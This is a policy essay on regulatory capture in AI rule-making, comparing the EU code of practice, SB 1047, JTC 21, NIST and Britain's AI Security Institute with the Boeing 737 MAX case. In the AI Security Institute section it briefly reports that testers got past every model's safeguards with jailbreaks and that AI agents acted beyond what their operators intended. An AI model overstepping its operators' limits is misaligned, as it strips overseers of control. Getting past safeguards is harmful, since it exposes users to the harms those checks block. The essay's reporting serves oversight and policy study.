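Influence is easier to trace in public comments on proposed US rules, because the comment, the proposal and the final rule are all on file. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that comments from businesses influenced the content of the final rules, while other comments did not, and that business influence grew with the share of comments from businesses.

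Of all these studies, this one comes closest to showing that industry action changed a text, but it lacks an account of the public interest. If an agency deletes an impossible requirement after a firm points out the problem, that counts as influence, and so does deleting a good requirement because a firm dislikes it.

Tran and colleagues found that universities' comments on AI rules contained 2.4 times as many citations as businesses' comments of equal length, and about eight times as many research articles. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual firms did. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which firms describe their experience and their associations argue the law.

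An older study of environmental rules seems to contradict this, but it measured different things. Wendy Wagner and two colleagues examined 90 US rules on toxic substances and found that regulated firms sent the vast majority of the detailed comments and dominated the informal meetings, according to The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*. Tran and colleagues counted citations, so they missed uncited information, such as an engineer's account of how her own company's model behaves, and they had no records of meetings.

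They also found that commenters of every kind cite themselves. Thirty-eight organisations, about 5% of those they examined, produced 55% of the self-citations. Thirteen were civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. An official who worries about relying on one party's material therefore has reason to check submissions from civil society groups as well as businesses.

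### Other explanations for the same facts

A company may get its way because it is right. Carpenter (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, argues that researchers have spent decades matching regulators' decisions to industry's wishes without ruling out innocent explanations. Officials may have given fair weight to a group they are supposed to listen to, or the public and the industry may have wanted the same thing.

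We can test this explanation by looking at what happens to the rule when the facts change. AI providers told the drafters of the EU code that there were too few qualified outside testers, and the code exempts a provider that searches and finds none. If qualified testers are easy to find in 2028 and providers still routinely fail to find them, scarcity will no longer explain the exception, and a wish to avoid outside testing will be the more likely reason.

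Groups other than companies also try to shape AI rules. The economist Bruce Yandle described alliances of "bootleggers and Baptists", after the American laws that restricted alcohol sales. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited from them. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, applies the idea to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers. It argues that the advocates' warnings persuade lawmakers to consider mainly restrictive options, and that large developers under pressure from competitors then help design rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The two groups needn't coordinate or like each other.

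Large companies could plausibly benefit from a law that requires what they already do. One expert told Wei and colleagues that they may want such a law so that competitors have to match them. SB 1047 would have judged a developer's safety protocol partly against those of its peers, which would have suited a company with a head start. SAFA is a stronger candidate for capture, because its founders would help decide which rivals' models count as frontier models.

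Most of the evidence, however, suggests that large companies are not seeking strict rules to keep out competitors. On the EU's code and on SB 1047, they mainly asked for lighter duties, and even Anthropic wanted a smaller role for the state. The use of AI rules to affect competition came up in only three of the 17 interviews. Compliance costs are a small obstacle next to the cost of computing, and one expert thought the idea of a regulatory barrier made no sense for companies that spend a billion dollars on a training run, though a rule can still hurt a company that spends far less.

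Carpenter and Moss say that unions or activists, as well as companies, can capture a regulation. Their test gives a mixed result for SB 1047. Safety groups sponsored the bill, and the director of one sponsor's sister organisation co-founded a firm that might have sold the audits the bill required. People with an interest in the bill therefore acted deliberately. But the governor vetoed it, so policy did not shift.

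Warning of capture can be a way to oppose regulation. R Street concludes that private governance may be better than state rules. Dickinson warns that lawmakers who hurry to protect people from AI may enable capture instead, because AI changes fast, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Those conditions make capture more likely, but they aren't proof that any particular rule has been captured. Private bodies face the same conditions and usually have fewer public records.

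Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some of these warnings, particularly when they come from companies that stand to gain from having no rules. One of their examples is Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. A forum post called *Reverse Regulatory Capture* recommends equal suspicion of companies that ask for regulation and companies that oppose it. That is sensible, but a self-interested warning can still be correct.

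### One clause of the EU code, graded

Birhane and colleagues present the EU code of practice as an example of dilution, in which human rights protections weakened with each draft until they became optional. Gardhouse and colleagues write that industry participation shaped the code "to a significant extent". The clause on large-scale discrimination is a good place to check such claims, because all four drafts are public and leaked papers show what two companies wanted.

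| What the charge needs | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| An account of the public interest | The AI Act counts harm to fundamental rights as a possible systemic risk | The Act limits systemic risk to dangers specific to the most capable models, and crude models discriminate too | Fair |
| A shift towards the companies' position | Every provider had to assess the risk under the December 2024 draft, but not under the March 2025 draft | The final text still makes providers consider fundamental rights | Strong |
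| Harm to the public from the shift | Providers can now decide that the risk doesn't apply to their model | Other parts of the Act cover discrimination in areas such as hiring | Fair |
| Deliberate action by the companies | Google and Microsoft asked for the change in identical words | None | Strong |
| Proof that the action caused the shift | The change followed the request | Several other causes would explain it equally well | Weak |

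The statute's account of the public interest is usable here but ambiguous. Readers who stress its reference to fundamental rights will conclude that discrimination belonged on the list, while those who stress "high-impact capabilities" will conclude that the chairs corrected a mistake. The chairs' reading of the statute in December somewhat supports the campaigners.

The shift is easy to see, although for discrimination it came in a single draft and not at every stage. It is harder to say how much the public lost. Once the Act's rules on high-risk systems apply, they will cover a company's use of a general-purpose model to screen job applicants, so a separate check on the model may add little. But the EU has postponed those rules until December 2027 at the earliest, and until then the clause would have done more than its critics acknowledge.

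Causation is the weakest part of the case. The leaked papers went to member states, but the chairs wrote the code. Someone would have to show that a government passed the request on, or that the companies made it to the chairs directly. The companies may well have done so, in written comments or in the provider workshops, but there are no public minutes to confirm it.

The change may have had other causes. The chairs may have found the legal argument convincing. The Commission was trying to reduce regulatory burdens and may have wanted a shorter list. The drafters also included researchers known for their work on catastrophic risks, and the four risks that stayed on the list (weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and manipulation) are close to the ones such researchers worry about most. If the drafters' own outlook explains the change, the companies got what they wanted with little involvement,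 and the safety community's priorities had more influence than Google's.

A charge of capture holds only if every part of it is true, so the whole charge is usually less certain than any one part. If someone is 60% sure that the original duty served the public better and 50% sure that the companies' action caused a good part of the change, and the two judgments are independent, she should be only 30% sure that this was capture. Carpenter and Moss also require policy to move towards the industry consistently or repeatedly, which a single clause can't show. The evidence supports a finding that the companies tried to influence the clause and that the result suited them.

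A California bill on training data shows how better records affect the grades. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) traces the bill's amendments. The bill first required developers to publish a description of the data they had used. Opponents objected that the requirement was hard to meet, used vague terms and threatened trade secrets. Committee members then changed "a description" to "a high-level summary" and narrowed the definition of AI. Later amendments let companies give the amount of data in general ranges and exempted systems that operate aircraft.

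The legislature's published analyses set out the objections at each stage, and the amendments correspond closely to them, so the evidence that opponents' action caused the changes is much stronger than it is for the EU clause. The dispute is mostly about whether the changes served the public interest. A novelist who wants to know whether a company trained a model on her books might find out from a list of datasets but probably wouldn't from a high-level summary. Whether her interest outweighs the company's trade secrets is a value judgment that can't be settled from the drafting record.

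### The missing records

For the EU code, the most useful missing record is a list of the requests that the chairs refused. Suppose the companies asked for 20 changes and got 11, but the chairs would have made 8 of those anyway because the objections were sound or because others had asked too. The companies' pressure then accounts for only 3, and an observer who picks one of the 11 at random has about a 27% chance of finding one of those 3. Campaigners and journalists pick the examples that look worst, which may improve the odds, but nobody can say by how much.

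To compare how often the chairs accepted similar requests from companies, academics and charities, a researcher would need every submission with the commenter's name on it, but the published drafts describe commenters only by group.

Minutes of the provider workshops would show whether the companies raised discrimination with the chairs, what reasons they gave and whether anyone disagreed. The consultants' summaries of the comments would show what the chairs read. Working drafts dated between January and March 2025 would show whether the change came before or after a particular meeting. If the chairs had moved discrimination before the companies asked, the charge would fail.

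Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee studied lobbying at OIRA by using plagiarism-detection software to compare the text agencies submitted for review with the text that came out. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, they found that business groups in particular succeed in getting rules changed there. The method works because it compares drafts from before and after the lobbying. The EU published four versions of its code in eight months, so comparing one version with the next would capture the combined effects of several weeks of meetings, comments and politics.

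Officials often withhold commenters' names for a decent reason. California's working group on AI received more than 60 responses to its draft, with at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) summarises them without saying who wrote what, because the group had promised respondents privacy. That promise may have made people franker, but readers can't match a change in the report to a company's request. US agencies post most comments on federal rules online, but Tran and colleagues still had to file a freedom-of-information request to get 146 of the comments they studied.

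Better records would help least in detecting agenda-setting, the channel of influence that the most experts named. If a company persuades officials over a year of conversations that a risk isn't worth regulating, the first draft won't include a clause on it, and comparing drafts won't reveal the company's influence. The only evidence might be in officials' calendars and early briefing notes, and officials who gradually adopted the company's view may not remember where it came from.

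## Process designs that protect independent judgment

Better records would help an observer judge afterwards whether a company had skewed a rule in its favour. Officials can also organise the drafting to make this harder, while still drawing on the engineers' knowledge. Governments have tried most ways of doing this in other fields, so there is some evidence about each.

### Taking the facts and writing the words

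The easiest safeguard is to let companies supply evidence while public staff write the text. Officials then don't have to find the gaps in a draft that somebody else wrote. EU legislators did this when they accepted OpenAI's point that repeated legal assessments would slow safety fixes, but wrote their own exemption instead of using the company's.

Officials learn more when they ask companies for records instead of opinions. To set a deadline for reporting incidents, for example, they can ask a company how long its last five incidents took to diagnose and request the logs. This produces evidence that a rival or an academic can dispute, whereas asking how long the deadline should be invites the company to state its preference.

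None of these designs helps officials who can't judge the answers experts give them. When NIST staff asked where a suspicious constant in Dual_EC_DRBG came from, they got a poor answer, and NIST published the standard anyway.

Public staff also make mistakes that engineers wouldn't, such as SB 1047's early requirement for a full test plan before training. That mistake did little harm because Anthropic could read the bill and object while legislators were still amending it.

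### Floors in the law

A floor is a minimum that the people who write the details can't go below. In the model of the regulator and the engineer, a floor lets the regulator get some value even from a badly biased expert. Officials can also enforce a floor without matching the industry's expertise.

Under the output floor in the Basel III banking rules, a bank that uses its own risk models must still hold at least 72.5% of the capital that the standard method would require. If the standard method gives €10 billion and the bank's models give €6 billion, the bank must hold €7.25 billion. Supervisors don't have to find a fault in the bank's models, or even know whether there is one. The drawback is that a bank whose loans really are as safe as its models estimate must hold €1.25 billion too much, which gives it less reason to prefer safe borrowers.

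A minimum requirement works only if someone rejects a text that falls below it, and the Commission says it could not reject the EU code's energy exemption on its own.

Legislators can sensibly set requirements that take little engineering judgment, such as how many days an outside tester gets, who pays for the test and whether the public sees the result, but they are poorly equipped to choose the tests. They should also let an agency tighten the requirements later, because fixed minimums become outdated, as SB 1047's $100 million cost threshold would have. If legislators don't know whether companies will favor rules that are too weak or too strict, they need to set maximums as well as minimums.

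### A public body that can say no

The power grid is a better example of refusal than the EU code. In April 2013 gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a substation in California. The largely industry-run body that writes standards for the North American grid had no mandatory standard on physical attacks. In March 2014 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered the body to produce one within 90 days, and it took 77.

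FERC approved the standard that November but objected to one word. The draft covered substations whose loss could cause "widespread instability", and FERC said that "widespread" had no clear meaning and could let owners leave out important sites. The industry body deleted it. FERC can't write the grid's standards itself, but it could require the industry body to submit one by a deadline and send part of it back, and it employed engineers who noticed the problem with the wording.

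The European Commission is weaker on both the code and the technical standards. It says it can't send back a single clause of the code, and it has no substitute ready for any part of the standards it leaves out. The AI Act does let the Commission write common rules for general-purpose models itself if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. That threat works only if drafters believe the Commission would carry it out, and the Commission mostly lacks the staff to write such rules.

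A regulator that rejects a text late leaves companies without guidance and gets blamed for the delay. It therefore helps to review early drafts, as Commission officials did with the JTC 21 standards in February 2025.

### Balanced seats, and money to fill them

The US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires committees that advise federal agencies to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". They must also announce their meetings, keep minutes and, in most cases, meet in public. A federal official attends each meeting and can end it. Most committees expire after two years unless the government renews them.

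The Act gives no formula for balance, and courts have seldom overturned a committee for lacking it. Agencies have also avoided other protections. Congressional auditors reported in 2004 that some departments wanted independent advice from experts but labelled them "representatives" of a group, who don't go through conflict-of-interest review. The Homeland Security secretary may exempt the department's committees from the Act. In 2024, the department used the law that grants this power to set up an AI Safety and Security Board, whose members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia.

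The European Commission's 2016 rules for its expert groups separate independent members from representatives. People appointed as independent individuals must declare their interests, and the Commission publishes the declarations. Organisations such as companies and charities sit openly as representatives. A public register lists the members and should contain the agendas and minutes.

The European Commission's rules for expert groups ask for balanced membership only as far as possible. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which worked under these rules, had four ethicists among its 52 members. Outsiders could count the seats because the membership list was published, whereas campaigners had to search LinkedIn to do the same for JTC 21, the European committee that drafts AI standards.

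The European Ombudsman asked the Commission whether it would apply similar rules on composition, conflicts of interest and transparency to JTC 21. The Commission objects that strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude the providers. That is a good reason not to demand independence from everyone on the committee, but it doesn't rule out having company representatives sit openly as representatives, with their employers named on a public list.

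Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, propose a vetted group of independent researchers to keep the EU's standards for testing general-purpose models up to date. They suggest housing it in either the AI Act's scientific panel, whose members may not work for a provider, or its advisory forum, where industry has seats by law and the European standards bodies are permanent members. The panel seems the better place to draft the standards, and forum members could then raise objections.

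A process that is balanced on paper also fails when only companies can pay for the time it takes to participate. California's utilities regulator uses money from utility customers to reimburse consumer groups that make a "substantial contribution" to one of its decisions. It pays them afterwards, so a group needs savings to take part. The US Federal Trade Commission paid some participants in its rule-making from 1975, but businesses complained that it was funding its own supporters. Congress restricted the scheme in 1980, and it soon lapsed.

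Funding should cover drafting as well as attendance, because by one insider's account no more than five of about twenty participants write the AI standards. If a specialist costs £120,000 a year and drafting takes half her time, funding four specialists to draft would cost £240,000 a year. A fixed grant for several years would make it harder for the funder to punish a group for unwelcome opinions.

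### Drafts, minutes and reasons

Publishing each draft lets outsiders find errors and lets researchers see when a clause changed, but not who asked for the change. A 1993 US executive order required agencies to identify the changes they made to major rules at the suggestion of the White House office that reviews them. Auditors later found that agencies did this unevenly, and some barely documented the changes.

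A change log would do the same for AI rules. Each entry would give the request, which organisation made it and why, and whether the drafters agreed. The log would have to include refusals, because researchers most lack a record of the requests that the EU code's chairs turned down. Drafters already write down most of this for themselves.

Engineers may speak less freely if minutes are published. The minutes could name the speaker's organisation but not the speaker, and could withhold details of an unfixed vulnerability for a few months, though some candour would still be lost.

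Logs can also make capture easier if a court can strike down a rule because officials overlooked one submission. Companies then have a reason to send thousands of pages, which Wagner thinks is how agencies get overwhelmed. A page limit on comments, with data in an annex, would reduce the burden.

### Expiry dates for exceptions

Many concessions to companies rest on facts that may change, such as the shortage of qualified testers that justified an exception in the EU code. Setting a review date means somebody has to check whether those facts still hold. But the review also gives companies another chance to lobby, and if a duty lapses when the review isn't finished on time, they can escape the duty just by causing a delay.

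It is safer to put the expiry date on the exception. Under the EU's restrictions on hazardous substances in electronics, a manufacturer that can't yet do without lead in some component can get an exemption, usually for up to five years. To renew it, the company must apply at least 18 months before it ends and show that the substitute still doesn't work.

An exemption stays in force until the Commission decides whether to renew it, and some decisions have taken years. Exemptions should instead end on their set date unless officials have renewed them, though this would sometimes punish companies for the regulator's slowness.

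Tests also need review dates. Paskov and colleagues note that a benchmark becomes less reliable as its questions leak into models' training data, and that rigid testing standards could do harm.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

All these safeguards work better if the government can check what companies tell it. Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-documented attempt to build that capacity for AI. It lists more than 100 technical staff, £66 million in annual funding, and priority use of a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion. Its interim director was the chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

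Ordinary civil service pay would not attract such people. Jobijoba's *Societal Resilience Data Scientist / Research Scientist*, a copy of a 2025 job advert, gives a scale from £65,000 to £145,000, outside the government's usual pay framework for digital specialists. At the top of the scale, the base salary is £68,770 and a "technical talent allowance" adds £76,230, more than half the total. Companies still pay more, and the institute asks only that recruits be able to stay for two years, according to Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, nonetheless credit the institute with bringing top technical people into government.

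The AI Security Institute wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it tools and details of their safeguards that they do not publish. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the US to test Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had kept from the public because of its hacking ability. The institute's findings came out six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

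The AI Security Institute's clearest contribution is comparing systems from different companies. A company knows its own safeguards well but rarely sees a rival's before release, whereas the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 systems. Testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried, and protection varied between companies, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. However, the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models.

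Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that testing before release found dozens of vulnerabilities. Companies test their own models too, so presumably they had missed many of these or had not yet fixed them, though that doesn't mean they hid anything.

The institute also warned in July 2026 that tests that use little computing power can understate how dangerous a model is in cyberattacks, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A company could report the result of such a test honestly and still mislead a regulator. Officials who had never run a test with more computing power would have no way of knowing.

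In-house testing carries its own risks. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament about several cases that summer in which AI agents acted beyond what their operators intended. The institute itself had reported some of them, as had OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Access by consent

The institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute their newest models until US agencies had reviewed them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that the office of the US national cyber director made the request and that Anthropic had already declined to submit another model that month. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days before access resumed. By 12 October, The Straits Times had relayed a report, in *US reverses course on Britain’s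 testing of AI models* (2026), that the administration had dropped its request.

The interruption was short, but it came just as both companies released new models, and it showed that access depends on their home government as well as on the companies.

British politicians have been arguing since the summer about whether to put AI testing on a legal footing. In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system but did not rule out legislation (eWeek, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, 2026). The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, wants a regulator that can compel access and set conditions for release (MLex, *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*, 2026). In October the government proposed a clause that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever they are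 based. Smith (2026) objected to the clause's breadth in an opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*.

In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British AI policy, including the lack of statutory access and the lack of any power to halt a release. The committee noted that nothing obliges a company to act when the institute's assessment differs from its own.

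Compulsion would have a drawback, because companies shared private tools and spoke frankly by consent, and under a legal order they may hand over only what it lists. Most of the leading developers are also outside Britain's jurisdiction, though Britain could restrict their sales there. Officials would probably do best with a legal right that they seldom use, since companies would know that refusing gains them little.

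The EU's AI Act lets the AI Office test models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, but the Office has few staff for the job. In the US, CAISI has no such legal power and little money. The Next Web points out that a company could find its model dangerous, decline a CAISI test and still legally release the model. 李 reports that some planners of SAFA, the company-run standards body, think CAISI may lack the resources for the testing that frontier models need. They want to add more tests, an offer that is hard to refuse when the public tester is underfunded.

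### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long appointed manufacturers' employees to check on its behalf that designs meet safety rules, because it can't hire enough engineers to inspect every part. By the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees belonged to the company's unit for this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them.

The MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down and relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

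Boeing first designed MCAS to move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew of this change but key certification engineers did not. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

A joint review by American and foreign aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and so could not independently assess how Boeing proposed to certify it. Separate FAA teams had received information about the system in fragments.

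In September 2020, the House transportation committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a simulated MCAS failure in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew of this, and the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in that role said they had perceived undue pressure. The committee also described FAA managers overruling their own specialists after Boeing objected.

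Another official panel, appointed by the transportation secretary, decided in January 2020 that delegation was sound and needed only improvement. Some evidence supported this view, since American airlines had their safest decade under delegation. Nobody can prove that FAA engineers would have caught the flaw in the 737 MAX's flight-control software by doing the checks themselves. But with so few of its staff overseeing so many Boeing employees, the agency lost track of a change that made the software about four times as powerful.

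That December, Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules for it. The FAA now approves each company employee who acts on its behalf, and it may not delegate findings on critical systems until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will react. The FAA had already taken back the job of certifying each new MAX as fit to fly, and it began sharing that job with Boeing again only in September 2025.

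EU AI rules let providers decide for themselves which changes to a model are "material" enough to require a new assessment. This is the same weakness that let Boeing decide what to tell the FAA about a revised system. A regulator with a small staff should probably review model changes first.

### Five processes compared

| Process | Who picks the experts | Who drafts | What is public | Who can refuse | Who can check companies' claims |
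|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The AI Office | Independent chairs | Drafts, but not minutes of provider workshops or a log of requests | The Commission (whole text only); companies, by not signing | The AI Office, since August 2026 |
| JTC 21 | National standards bodies | Working groups that include company staff | Drafts at the comment stage, but not minutes or employers | National bodies, by vote; the Commission, by not citing all or part | Rival engineers on the committee; Commission staff review the text |
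| NIST guidance | NIST, though anyone may comment | NIST staff | Drafts and written comments, but little of the consortium's work | The White House, by ordering changes; companies, by ignoring it | CAISI, where companies agree to tests |
| California working group | The governor | Academics and policy researchers | Draft and final reports, with unnamed responses | The legislature and governor, by not acting on it | No testing body of its own |
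| SAFA, as planned | The founding companies | Not settled | Press reports so far | Companies, by not joining | Not settled |

Of the five processes, JTC 21's gives companies the most control over the wording and NIST's gives them the least. By that measure NIST's process is the best, although its text is also subject to the most direct political control. The EU code had independent drafters, but it needed companies' signatures, so companies could press for changes from outside.

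### One rule, worked through

The country and all the figures in this example are invented. A parliament wants to decide when a new AI model needs outside testing.

The statute sets the rules that require little engineering judgment. Outside testers get at least 15 working days with any model above a capability threshold before its release. The regulator may require up to 60, and will require the full 60 unless companies' records justify a shorter period. The developer pays for the testing, but the regulator assigns the tester.

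The last provision changes what companies do. Three developers write that 15 days is enough and send no records. A fourth, which would prefer 30 days to 60, sends logs showing that its own team found its worst flaw on day 22. The regulator now has evidence that the other three must address.

Her technical institute then repeats the exercise on a model already on sale that has 20 known flaws. The institute's testers find 7 of them in 15 days, 16 in 30 and 18 in 60. Engineers can establish these numbers, but they can't say whether finding two more flaws is worth another 30 days of delay. The regulator's board decides this in public and chooses 30 days.

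A twelve-member advisory group discusses the draft. Four members come from developers and three from charities that receive a grant for their time. The developers object that they update their models every week, so a 30-day test for each update would stop them from fixing security holes, and everyone agrees that this is true.

One company proposes to exempt updates that "do not materially increase risk". The regulator's staff instead exempt an update if the new version scores within a set margin of the tested version on a screening test, which the institute runs in a day. A charity's expert points out that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so staff deny the exemption to any version that the company will publish for download.

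The regulator publishes the final rule with a log of 31 requests that names the organisation behind each. She accepted 12 of them. The process has taken 14 months, longer than an industry body would need.

The exemption ends after two years unless she renews it. In that time, companies use it for 140 updates. The institute gives full tests to 20 of them, chosen at random, and finds that 3 should not have qualified. That suggests about 21 of the 140 should not have qualified, although with so small a sample the true number could be from about 5 to 50. She renews the exemption with a narrower margin.

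The statute applies only to models that a company releases. If developers had persuaded the ministry before the first draft that regulation should begin at release, the advisory group would never have discussed models used only internally. The log would contain no record of this influence, because nobody would have had to request a change.
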